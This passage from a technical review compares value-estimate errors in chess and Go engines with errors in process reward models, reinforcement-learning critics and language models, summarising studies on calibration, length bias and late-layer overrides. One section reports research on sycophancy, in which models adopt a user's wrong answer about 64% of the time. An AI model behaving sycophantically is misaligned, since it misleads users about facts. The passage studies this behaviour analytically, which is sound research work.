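Crystal is a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. All of these scores are low, given that 46 of the 53 positions are draws and an engine that always answered "draw" would score 87%. AlphaZero's score rose only about four points with a hundred times as much search, and part of that gain may come from training, since the version that searched longer had also trained longer.

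Fortresses are the main counterexample to a general defensive bias. An engine that simply overrated solid defence should have little trouble evaluating them as draws, but the puzzles show that a material advantage can outweigh a perfect defence in an engine's evaluation. They do not rule out a narrower bias, since a network could overvalue a sheltered king in ordinary positions and still fail to recognise a fortress.

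### Training on the puzzle positions

Training on the positions helped far more than search did. Zahavy and colleagues started half of the self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving the agent the solutions, and the new agent solved 96% of the set. They report that the ordinary agent solved 3.6% in this comparison but 40.9% elsewhere in the paper, apparently with the same amount of training and search. The paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is large even when measured against the higher figure. The new agent must have judged at least five of the seven decisive positions correctly, so it had not just learned to call every blocked position a draw.

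The agent learned particular fortresses without learning what makes a fortress hold. When the researchers trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, it solved 15, but many of the test positions were variations of ones it had trained on. When they kept the original Penrose position and all its variations out of training, it solved only 2 of those 17, although 15 of them are draws.

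One remaining difficulty involved the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The network receives a counter for these moves. When the researchers started some games with the counter above zero, the agent solved the entire set, presumably because draws came sooner and were easier to learn from. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, Dietrich Kappe reports a similar effect in a Leela network trained only on endgames. After he varied the counter in 10% of the starting positions, typical evaluations of drawn endgames fell from around 2.5 to around 0.2. He gives these figures as an illustration, without a systematic test.

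Current engines may do better on fortresses than the table suggests. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and there seem to be no comparable results for engines from 2025 and 2026. In a June forum post, *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, Blass (2026) says that Stockfish often evaluates drawn endgames as exactly equal even without tablebases. That is one user's impression of ordinary endgames, which are much easier to recognise as draws than the Penrose positions.

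### What more search can repair

Search corrects a wrong estimate best when evidence of the error appears within a few moves. After a sound sacrifice, the attacker soon wins material or gives checkmate, so a short search is usually enough.

Correcting a value error takes a lot of search when the decisive moment is further ahead in the game or the value head rates the wrong branch higher, as in Leela's pawn endgame. AlphaZero's self-play searches were too short to correct such an error, so the error could also enter the policy head's training targets.

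Errors about fortresses are harder for search to correct because Black's extra pieces, which mislead the evaluation, remain on the board in nearly every line, so averaging preserves the mistake. The 50-move rule produces a draw only after 100 plies. Repeating the position would produce one sooner, but a search won't choose repetition if it rates Black's other moves as winning. Attacks on KataGo's rings can also work against very deep searches. Correcting errors like these requires different training data or exact calculation.

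Whether search corrects an excessive weight on king safety may depend on the position. In a sharp position, the attack soon succeeds or fails, so search should correct much of the error. In a quiet position, the king may stay well defended in every line, so even a long search would keep the bias. Quiet positions with known exact values would therefore be the better test of this bias.

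## Miscalibration in models that score language-model reasoning

Networks also estimate how well a language model is doing partway through a problem, but nobody has exact values to check these estimates against. A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing a series of reasoning steps before giving an answer. The steps written so far are like a position in a game, and their value is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

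Process reward models score each step of a language model's reasoning, often so that a program can choose the best of several solutions. Critics estimate the same kind of value during reinforcement learning, and training uses their estimates to select which parts of a solution to reinforce. Researchers have found large errors in both. The clearest feature bias is towards long steps, and none of the studies described here finds a counterpart to defensive bias.

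### The value of a partial solution

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the value of a partial solution as

p = P(the language model eventually gives a correct answer | question, steps so far)

The value of a partial solution corresponds to the result under the agent's own play, so it depends on which language model continues the solution. An exact value would be of little use. A perfect reasoner could discard a wrong step and start again, so nearly every partial solution would have a value of 1.

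Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe how a typical process reward model works. A marker follows each step, and at the marker the network produces raw outputs for the words "Yes" and "No". If these are z₁ and z₀, the score is

r = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

To make a training label, developers have a language model continue N times from the step and count the number K of continuations that reach the correct answer. Training then moves r towards K/N.

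Some process reward models are trained to assess whether a step is correct rather than to predict whether the final answer will be. Such a model should give a high score to a correct first step in a very hard problem, even if the language model will almost certainly fail later. The score looks far too optimistic if it is read as a forecast of success, which may explain part of the overestimation that researchers report.

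### Checking a score by sampling

In a hypothetical example, a process reward model scores a step 0.90. A researcher has the language model finish the solution eight times from that step, and five of the answers are correct. The success rate is 0.625, with a standard error of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 8), or 0.17. If the true success rate were 0.90, five or fewer successes would still occur about 4% of the time, so a researcher who checks thousands of steps will see many such cases. Showing that this particular score is overconfident takes more samples. With 40 successes in 64 continuations, the standard error would be 0.06, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

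Eight continuations per step are enough to measure an average error over many steps, because the sampling errors cancel. They do not cancel in the Brier score, so sampling noise alone gives a perfect model a score of 0.25/8, or about 0.03, on steps where the true success rate is 0.5. Steps from the same question are also correlated, like positions from the same game.

The estimate also holds only for the sampling method the researcher used. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding the text back into a language model may not restore the model's earlier state exactly.

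### Process reward models that overrate success

Park and colleagues used this method to test a process reward model with seven billion parameters, which had been the best small open model on an earlier benchmark. They took questions from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American contest. Six language models, none with more than eight billion parameters, each wrote eight solutions per question. The researchers then sampled eight continuations from every step.

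The scores were too high on average for every language model. The table gives results for three of them. The share of the error due to overestimates follows from the researchers' figures:

| Problems | Language model | Brier score | Share due to overestimates | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 92% | 0.069 |
| MATH500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 84% | 0.082 |
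| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 71% | 0.083 |
| AIME | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 | 99% | 0.003 |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.289 | 97% | 0.072 |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 97% | 0.069 |

Sampling noise is far too small to explain the uncorrected errors. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the expected calibration error was 0.51, so the scores differed from the success rates by about 51 percentage points on average.

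To correct the scores, Park and colleagues retrained a small part of the process reward model on sampled success rates. They gave it three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. If p̃ is the sampled success rate, the loss for quantile β is

β · max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p̃)

For β = 0.1, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the model learns to output a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed in about 90% of similar cases. The last column of the table uses the 50% output. Standard methods that apply the same adjustment to every score did worse, especially on AIME, because the size of the error varies between questions. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes using optimal transport to learn the whole range of quantiles instead.

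The corrected error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is very low, but a low error is easy to achieve here. The model solves only 0.4% of the problems per attempt, so a score of 0 for every step would be nearly perfect.

Overestimation matters when a program uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

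n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

The rule sets two attempts for a score of 0.90, but it would set five for the true rate of 0.63. With the uncorrected scores, it stopped after about one attempt per question on MATH500, and Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% right. The model got 47.6% right with a fixed 64 attempts per question. With the corrected scores, the rule used about 64% as many attempts as that, and the model got 46.2% right.

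As with chess moves, an equal overestimate for every candidate does no harm when a program only picks the highest-scoring solution.

### Scores learned from a different language model

A process reward model scores a step without information about which language model will continue the solution. Suppose a strong model succeeds from a given step 80% of the time and a weak one 30%. A process reward model that has learned the strong model's success rate perfectly will score the step 0.80, which is 0.50 too high for the weak model.

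Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success rate of the language model that produced the training labels, and q₂ is the success rate of the model whose solutions need scoring. The first difference is the process reward model's error, and the second comes from switching language models.

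The researchers tested both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the language model stayed the same, the errors centred on zero for a familiar type of problem but were much larger on a geometry set kept out of training. With a weaker language model and 16 continuations per step, the scores were too high on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, especially the unfamiliar ones. This supports the idea that the mismatch causes overestimation. However, the tests with and without the mismatch used different problem sets, so the language model was not the only thing that changed.

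Qiao and colleagues' correction uses several scoring heads on one network. It first gives more weight to the heads that best explain a separate set of labels, then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is that head's score, so that lower scores count more. In an invented example with two equally reliable heads, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and β = 0.3, the combined score falls from 0.75 to 0.68. On four benchmarks, the correction reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. Accuracy when choosing the best of 16 solutions rose from 55.0% to 56.5%.

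The researchers call this step conservatism, but they added it deliberately rather than finding it in a model. It works only where the heads disagree, so if all of them overrate a step equally, the score stays the same.

Li and colleagues address the noise in the labels. Sampling again from the same step can give a different success count K, so their model predicts a range of plausible success rates and is trained to assign high probability to the observed count. When choosing the best of 16 solutions, it was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than standard process reward models.

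Noise alone should not make scores too high, because K/N equals the true success rate on average. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, Li and colleagues' method chose slightly better solutions than a standard process reward model but had a slightly worse Brier score (0.225 against 0.209). So here too, better choices are not evidence of better value estimates.

### Critics in reinforcement learning

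Critics are closer to AlphaZero's value head, because they learn alongside the model whose results they predict. They are part of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models. Since the only reward usually comes at the end, the simplest way to credit a step is by the change in the critic's estimate:

A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

If A is positive, training makes the step more likely. An error in the value estimate cancels out if it is the same before and after the step, but an error that changes from step to step affects what the model learns.

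*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's estimates with the average result of 256 continuations from each step, an average with a standard error of about 0.03 or less. For a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. The share of its estimates within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to only about 65% during training. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one hardly more often than chance for most of training.

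The critics in these experiments explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, so they seemed well trained by the usual measure. But a critic could reach such a figure largely by telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare five next steps for the same question. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, and that the critic's errors grew later in the chain. They suspect that it had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied steps that follow.

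To correct the critic's miscalibration, VinePPO drops the critic and estimates the value of each step by averaging the results of nine continuations from it. The VinePPO paper compares this with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, since a program can resume a chain of reasoning from any point, as it can a game of Go. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and they identified the best next step much more reliably than the critic did. Each round of training took longer, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one.

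In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a clear pattern in a critic's errors. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to write long chains of reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, its answers became much shorter and less accurate.

The critic started as a copy of a reward model, which is a common practice. Reward models learn to score only finished answers, so the critic gave unfinished text low scores that rose as the text became more complete. PPO therefore credited early tokens (words or pieces of words) with an improvement that had not happened.

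PPO normally adds up the later changes in the estimate too, multiplying each successive change by a further factor of λ, usually 0.95. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token only because the text is getting longer, an early token receives false credit of about 0.001/(1 − 0.95), or 0.02. Tokens near the end receive less because fewer increases follow them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this preference for early tokens.

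The factor λ also weakens the training signal for the critic. For a token 100 tokens before the final reward, that reward makes up only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the target, and the rest comes from the critic's own estimates. Errors in those estimates can then pass into later targets, as in Q-learning, although this rule does not take a maximum over actions.

Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on the final results of answers from a fixed language model. During later training, they kept λ at 1 for the critic, so that it always learned from final results, as AlphaZero's value head does, and used a lower λ for the language model. On AIME problems, ordinary PPO reached 5.6% accuracy. Pretraining the critic alone raised this to 29.4%, and adding the separate λ values raised it to 41.9%. A method without a critic reached 35.8%.

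### Length, confident wording and format

Yuan and colleagues' critic underrated text because it was unfinished. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a different bias in process reward models, which overrate steps for being long. They lengthened steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them. The same process reward model consistently scored the longer versions higher.

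Their correction trains a second network to estimate how much of the score comes from length, subtracts that part and adds a direct penalty for long steps. The table shows the accuracy and average length of the chosen solution when the process reward model picked one of 16:

| Language model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | MATH500 | 44.8% | 49.2% | 556 | 313 |
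| Llama-3-70B | GSM-Plus | 71.0% | 73.8% | 325 | 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 37.0% | 37.2% | 555 | 376 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5% | 61.4% | 336 | 239 |

The chosen solutions became much shorter in every case, but in some cases accuracy rose only slightly. These figures describe which solutions the program chose, while the test with lengthened steps measured the scores themselves.

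That test resembles the one-stone change Wang and colleagues made to Go rings, but they knew that their change hardly mattered to the game. Rewording a step can affect how the language model continues, even if the meaning stays the same. For example, a longer explanation might help the model avoid a later mistake, which would justify a higher score.

Sampling continuations from the short and long versions of a step would show whether the process reward model overrates length. In a hypothetical test, a researcher takes 200 steps from different questions, each with a short and a long version, and samples 64 continuations from each version. At a success rate of 0.6, the standard error of the average difference in success rate would be about √(2 × 0.24/64)/√200, or 0.006. If the model scored the long versions 0.08 higher on average but their success rate was only 0.01 higher, it would be overrating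 length by about 0.07.

Tests of reward models that score whole answers can use correctness as the standard. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes such a test with grade-school mathematics problems. A language model rewrites correct answers in a concise and a verbose form, and the test checks whether the reward model scores each version above an incorrect answer. A reward model without a length bias should succeed equally often with both versions. The test measures how often length changes which answer scores higher, but not the size of the error in a probability.

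The evidence on confident wording and familiar format also comes mainly from studies of reward models that score whole answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five stylistic features, including length and the number of paragraphs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, sensitivity to the style of particular language models and unnecessary blank space among known biases. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the confidence of the wording, so their experiment cannot show whether process reward models also favor confident wording.

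Correcting the error on one feature can worsen the error on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that penalising length is most likely to shift training pressure towards expressed confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). It also cites a 2025 study in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. The invented regression on king safety and piece activity carried a similar risk.

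### How far the comparison with games goes

A chain of reasoning has no opponent, so errors in the scores do not change sign from one step to the next. The language model may still fail to reach the answer after a step that was scored too high, but no opponent tries to exploit the error.

The labels are also less reliable in some ways. The rules of chess determine the result of a finished game, whereas Qiao and colleagues relied on another language model to judge whether answers were correct. A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. However, a label based on 16 continuations contains more information about a position's value than the single result AlphaZero gets from each game.

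The model being scored also changes during training. This happens in self-play too, but AlphaZero's value head keeps learning from the latest games. A process reward model usually stays fixed, so its scores can become wrong when the language model improves or when developers use the reward model to score a different one. Critics keep learning, but Yuan and colleagues showed that a critic with a poor starting point can do a lot of harm before it catches up.

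None of these studies finds an analogue of defensive bias, which here would mean overrating cautious steps, such as rechecking earlier work, relative to steps that advance the solution. Park and colleagues found a general overestimation of success, which is different from a preference for caution. The length bias might favour solutions with many checks, but Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps without adding checks. A preference for confident wording would, if anything, favour bold steps.

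Kazemnejad and colleagues' test with five next steps could be adapted to look for such a bias. Researchers would have the critic or process reward model score one step that rechecks the work and another that moves on, then sample continuations from both to estimate their success rates. If the scores consistently overestimated success more for rechecking steps than for steps that move on, the bias would be similar to that of a value head that overrates defence.

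## Comparable biases inside language models

Some language models play board games, and this makes them easier to compare with AlphaZero's networks than solving mathematics problems does. They have no value head, so researchers study their moves, stated beliefs or internal activations. Other experiments use ordinary questions and find correct answers that appear in a model's middle layers but do not reach its output, much as Leela's late layers drop winning sacrifices.

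### Threats and look-ahead in four-in-a-row

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play each other at the version of four-in-a-row that Lin and colleagues' AlphaZero agents played. Full reasoning is available for only 14 of the models, which produced 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree of the moves and replies in it. A person did the same for 140 traces, and the resulting trees matched GPT-5's exactly in 75% of cases. Most of the others differed only slightly.

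Models with larger search trees won more often. They looked ahead 1 to 3.5 plies on average, compared with 4 to 6 for people, although the human figure is an estimate from a model fitted to people's moves. Considering more first moves predicted a higher win rate, but searching deeper made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves.

The researchers then fitted van Opheusden and colleagues' evaluation to the language models' moves. Leaving out a term for the centre of the board, the score of a position that the language model has just moved to is

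h = Σ wᵢ [fᵢ(own) − C · fᵢ(opponent)]

where fᵢ and wᵢ are the pattern counts and weights, as before, and C is the extra weight on the opponent's patterns. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(h). One version of the model scored the position right after each candidate move. Another started from the end of each line in the search tree and worked back by minimax. The short-sighted version predicted the moves better for all 13 language models with enough data.

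To compare the language models, Chen and colleagues divided each pattern's weight by the weight for four in a row. None of these normalised weights correlated with win rate, but C did. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's patterns won more often.

The paper labels C "defensive bias", but a high C can be correct. Suppose the opponent has a three, and the language model can either block it or make a three of its own. If a three has weight 1, blocking scores 0 and attacking scores 1 − C. With C = 1 the model blocks half the time, and with C = 2 it blocks 73% of the time. Blocking is always correct here, so the correlation may mean that the weaker models give too little weight to immediate threats. A model could still block too much in other positions, but checking this would require comparing its moves with exact values. These results concern only the models' moves.

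To test whether the written reasoning affects the move, the researchers deleted parts of it in three language models and had each model choose again:

| Text deleted | Moves that changed in each model |
|---|---|
| Final decision and all reasoning about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Final decision and the longest reasoning about another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the first row, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
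| As in the third row, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The reasoning about the chosen move clearly matters, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper look-ahead hardly matters. They suggest that ignoring it may be sensible if the model's predictions become unreliable further ahead. However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move can contain a judgment such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by looking further ahead. Keeping that judgment could preserve the effect of the deleted look-ahead.

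### Board features inside a trained language model

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) looks for threats and other features inside small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained to play tic-tac-toe. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. After training, the models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and training setup.

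Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few active features. They arranged the results on a two-dimensional map and measured how well several properties separated the boards along its main axis. The table gives the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, for a middle layer of the best model:

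| Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 12 |

After training, the strategic situation (for example, whether the player must block or has a guaranteed win) became somewhat more prominent in the maps, but it was still far less prominent than the stage of the game. Such maps can distort distances, so probes on the raw activations are better evidence. These probes predicted the strategic situation about as well before training as after it.

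The model therefore has some information about threats, but training did not noticeably add to it. Nagar and Tan treat blocking and winning as values of the same property, so their analysis does not show whether the model represents one better than the other. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning, and the model may identify threats only while writing.

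A causal test used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, patching activations from one board into the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. The model chose that move in 10 pairs without patching and in 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The late activations therefore carry the move choice, but the test does not show which board features determine it. Patching only the activations that encode a threat would be more informative.

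### Confidence about a hidden piece

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured the probabilities that language models state during play, which are closer to a value estimate. The models played a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but a player can secretly transfer the role to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was the Regent. The game program recorded the Regent's true location, so Joshi could check the probabilities afterwards.

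The table shows how often the captured piece was the Regent when the model had given it a probability of at least about 0.5:

| Language model | Correct captures | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter output limit | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
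| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

A calibrated model would have been right in at least roughly half of these cases. Flash-Lite was clearly overconfident, and the result held in two separate batches of games (0 of 22 and 1 of 40). The other samples are too small to rank the models reliably, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is consistent with good calibration. Joshi also cites a benchmark in which Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of 15 models, so that model may not be typical.

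No predictor that Joshi tested, including an exact tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably did better than giving every opposing piece the same probability. Flash-Lite therefore unsurprisingly failed to locate the Regent, but its stated probabilities should have been lower.

Joshi found that high-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of the difference in Brier score between Flash-Lite and these equal probabilities. Part of this concentration arises because the Brier score squares errors, so a wrong prediction of 0.7 adds 0.49 and a wrong prediction of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The captures are also unrepresentative, since players tend to leave less important pieces exposed. Across all turns after the opening, however, Flash-Lite's probabilities were worse than equal ones.

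This is miscalibration in a stated belief about a hidden fact. It does not show how well the model estimates its chance of winning, or whether it prefers defence. The model's moves often had little to do with the belief it stated. In 73.6% of the 91 captures where Flash-Lite had named at least two possible Regents, it took a piece it had not named.

### Correct answers that late layers drop

The closest parallel to Leela's forgotten puzzles is an experiment with misleading examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt included up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so every positive sentence was labeled "negative" and vice versa.

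The researchers used the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues later adapted for Leela, to read the model's answer after each layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, accuracy with correct and incorrect examples was similar until about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones.

They then removed parts of the later layers. The table shows average accuracy over 14 tasks for GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points:

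| Later parts removed | GPT-J, wrong examples | GPT-J, correct examples | GPT-NeoX, wrong examples | GPT-NeoX, correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% | 45.2% | 61.7% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 44.4% | 60.9% |
| Feed-forward parts | 38.0% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 46.1% | 62.2% |

When GPT-J's prompt contains wrong examples, its accuracy is about 10 points higher without the later layers, so those layers must turn a correct answer into a wrong one in at least 10% of cases. Almost all of the effect comes from the attention heads. In GPT-NeoX, the gain from removing the later layers is too small to distinguish from chance. Halawi and colleagues report that reading the answer from an earlier layer also helped in the other models they tested, but the size of the benefit evidently varies.

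They also looked for attention heads that attend to and copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average. This identifies a specific competing process, although more than half of the gap remained.

Whether the copied answer is a mistake depends on the task. If 40 examples consistently swap two labels, a reader could reasonably conclude that the prompt asks for swapped labels, and the late layers would then be following it correctly. There is no such doubt about the right answer when a chess position has a forced checkmate. Random labels give the model no alternative rule to follow, yet they also lowered GPT-J's accuracy, by about half as much as consistently wrong labels.

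### Agreement with a mistaken user

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They added a sentence in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. Seven language models then chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. The models therefore do not seem to treat the user's opinion as evidence, since an expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's.

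The researchers used the logit lens to follow the preference for each answer through the layers. If l is an answer's raw score, they calculated

D(x) = (lₓ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

which is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preferences with and without the user's opinion separated at around layers 16 to 19. Without the opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer. With it, the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer.

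The title and abstract describe this as an override of learned knowledge. The model does answer more questions correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer, but this compares two separate runs. In the run with the opinion, there was no strong preference for the correct answer that later layers could reverse. The opinion seems to have kept that preference from forming. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the right move ranks first before it drops in rank.

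Wang and colleagues then patched activations between the two kinds of prompt. Copying them from the prompt without the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They patched layer 32, the model's last, where the activations are already close to the final output, so replacing them would change the answer whatever had caused the sycophancy. Patching layers 16 to 19, where the preferences separate, would be a better test of the cause.

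Sycophancy may also be more than one tendency. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion. The internal representations of the two were more unified in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B. A direction that reduces sycophancy in one model or on one kind of question might therefore not work for others.

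### Do the overrides share a mechanism?

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites both experiments as examples of correct answers that late layers override. All three studies use a form of the logit lens, but their evidence differs:

| Experiment | Correct answer found and then lost in the same run | Causal test | Competing tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess puzzles | Yes, in individual puzzles | Steering against concern for threats recovers many solutions | Probably a preference for safety, with no specific parts identified |
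| Wrong examples | Yes, at least in GPT-J | Removing late attention heads restores some accuracy | Copying of labels, partly traced to specific heads |
| Sycophancy | No strong correct preference appears | Patching the last layer changes the answer | Agreement with the user, inferred from the answers |

The first two experiments fit the same description but involve different parts of the network. In GPT-J, the late attention heads cause the loss and the feed-forward parts have almost no effect. In Leela, the final feed-forward part displaces most of the forgotten solutions.

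Another difference is that Leela's preference for safety comes from training and applies to every position, while the wrong labels and the user's opinion are in the prompt, and removing them removes the problem. A closer parallel in a language model would be a habit learned in training that overrides a correct answer even when the prompt contains no misleading text.

Both language-model experiments measure which answer the model chooses, so they correspond to Leela's policy head and are not evidence about value estimates. Neither experiment found a preference for safety. Copying a label or agreeing with a user may sometimes look cautious, but neither experiment tested whether caution was the reason.

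### Could it happen in mathematics?

Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether such overrides affect mathematical reasoning, but they argue that a reasoning model could have more trouble unlearning one than Leela would. Leela learns from a search that can find moves its policy head ranks low, but a reasoning model learns only from the solutions it writes. If a learned habit keeps the model from writing the right step, training has no successful solution to reinforce.

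How serious this is depends on how strong the habit is. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the correct move had an average probability of 16.9%. If a language model wrote a suppressed step with that probability, at least one of 16 independent attempts would include it about 95% of the time, and training could correct the habit. If a solution needed three such steps, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts would include all three would be only about 7%.

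A researcher could look for an override in mathematics by collecting problems where a familiar method leads to a wrong answer and applying the logit lens at the step where the solution goes wrong. If the correct continuation ranked first in a middle layer but not in a later one, the researcher could use ablation or steering to test what displaced it. As with the chess puzzles, the researcher would also need problems where the familiar method works, to check that the intervention had not simply made the model avoid that method.
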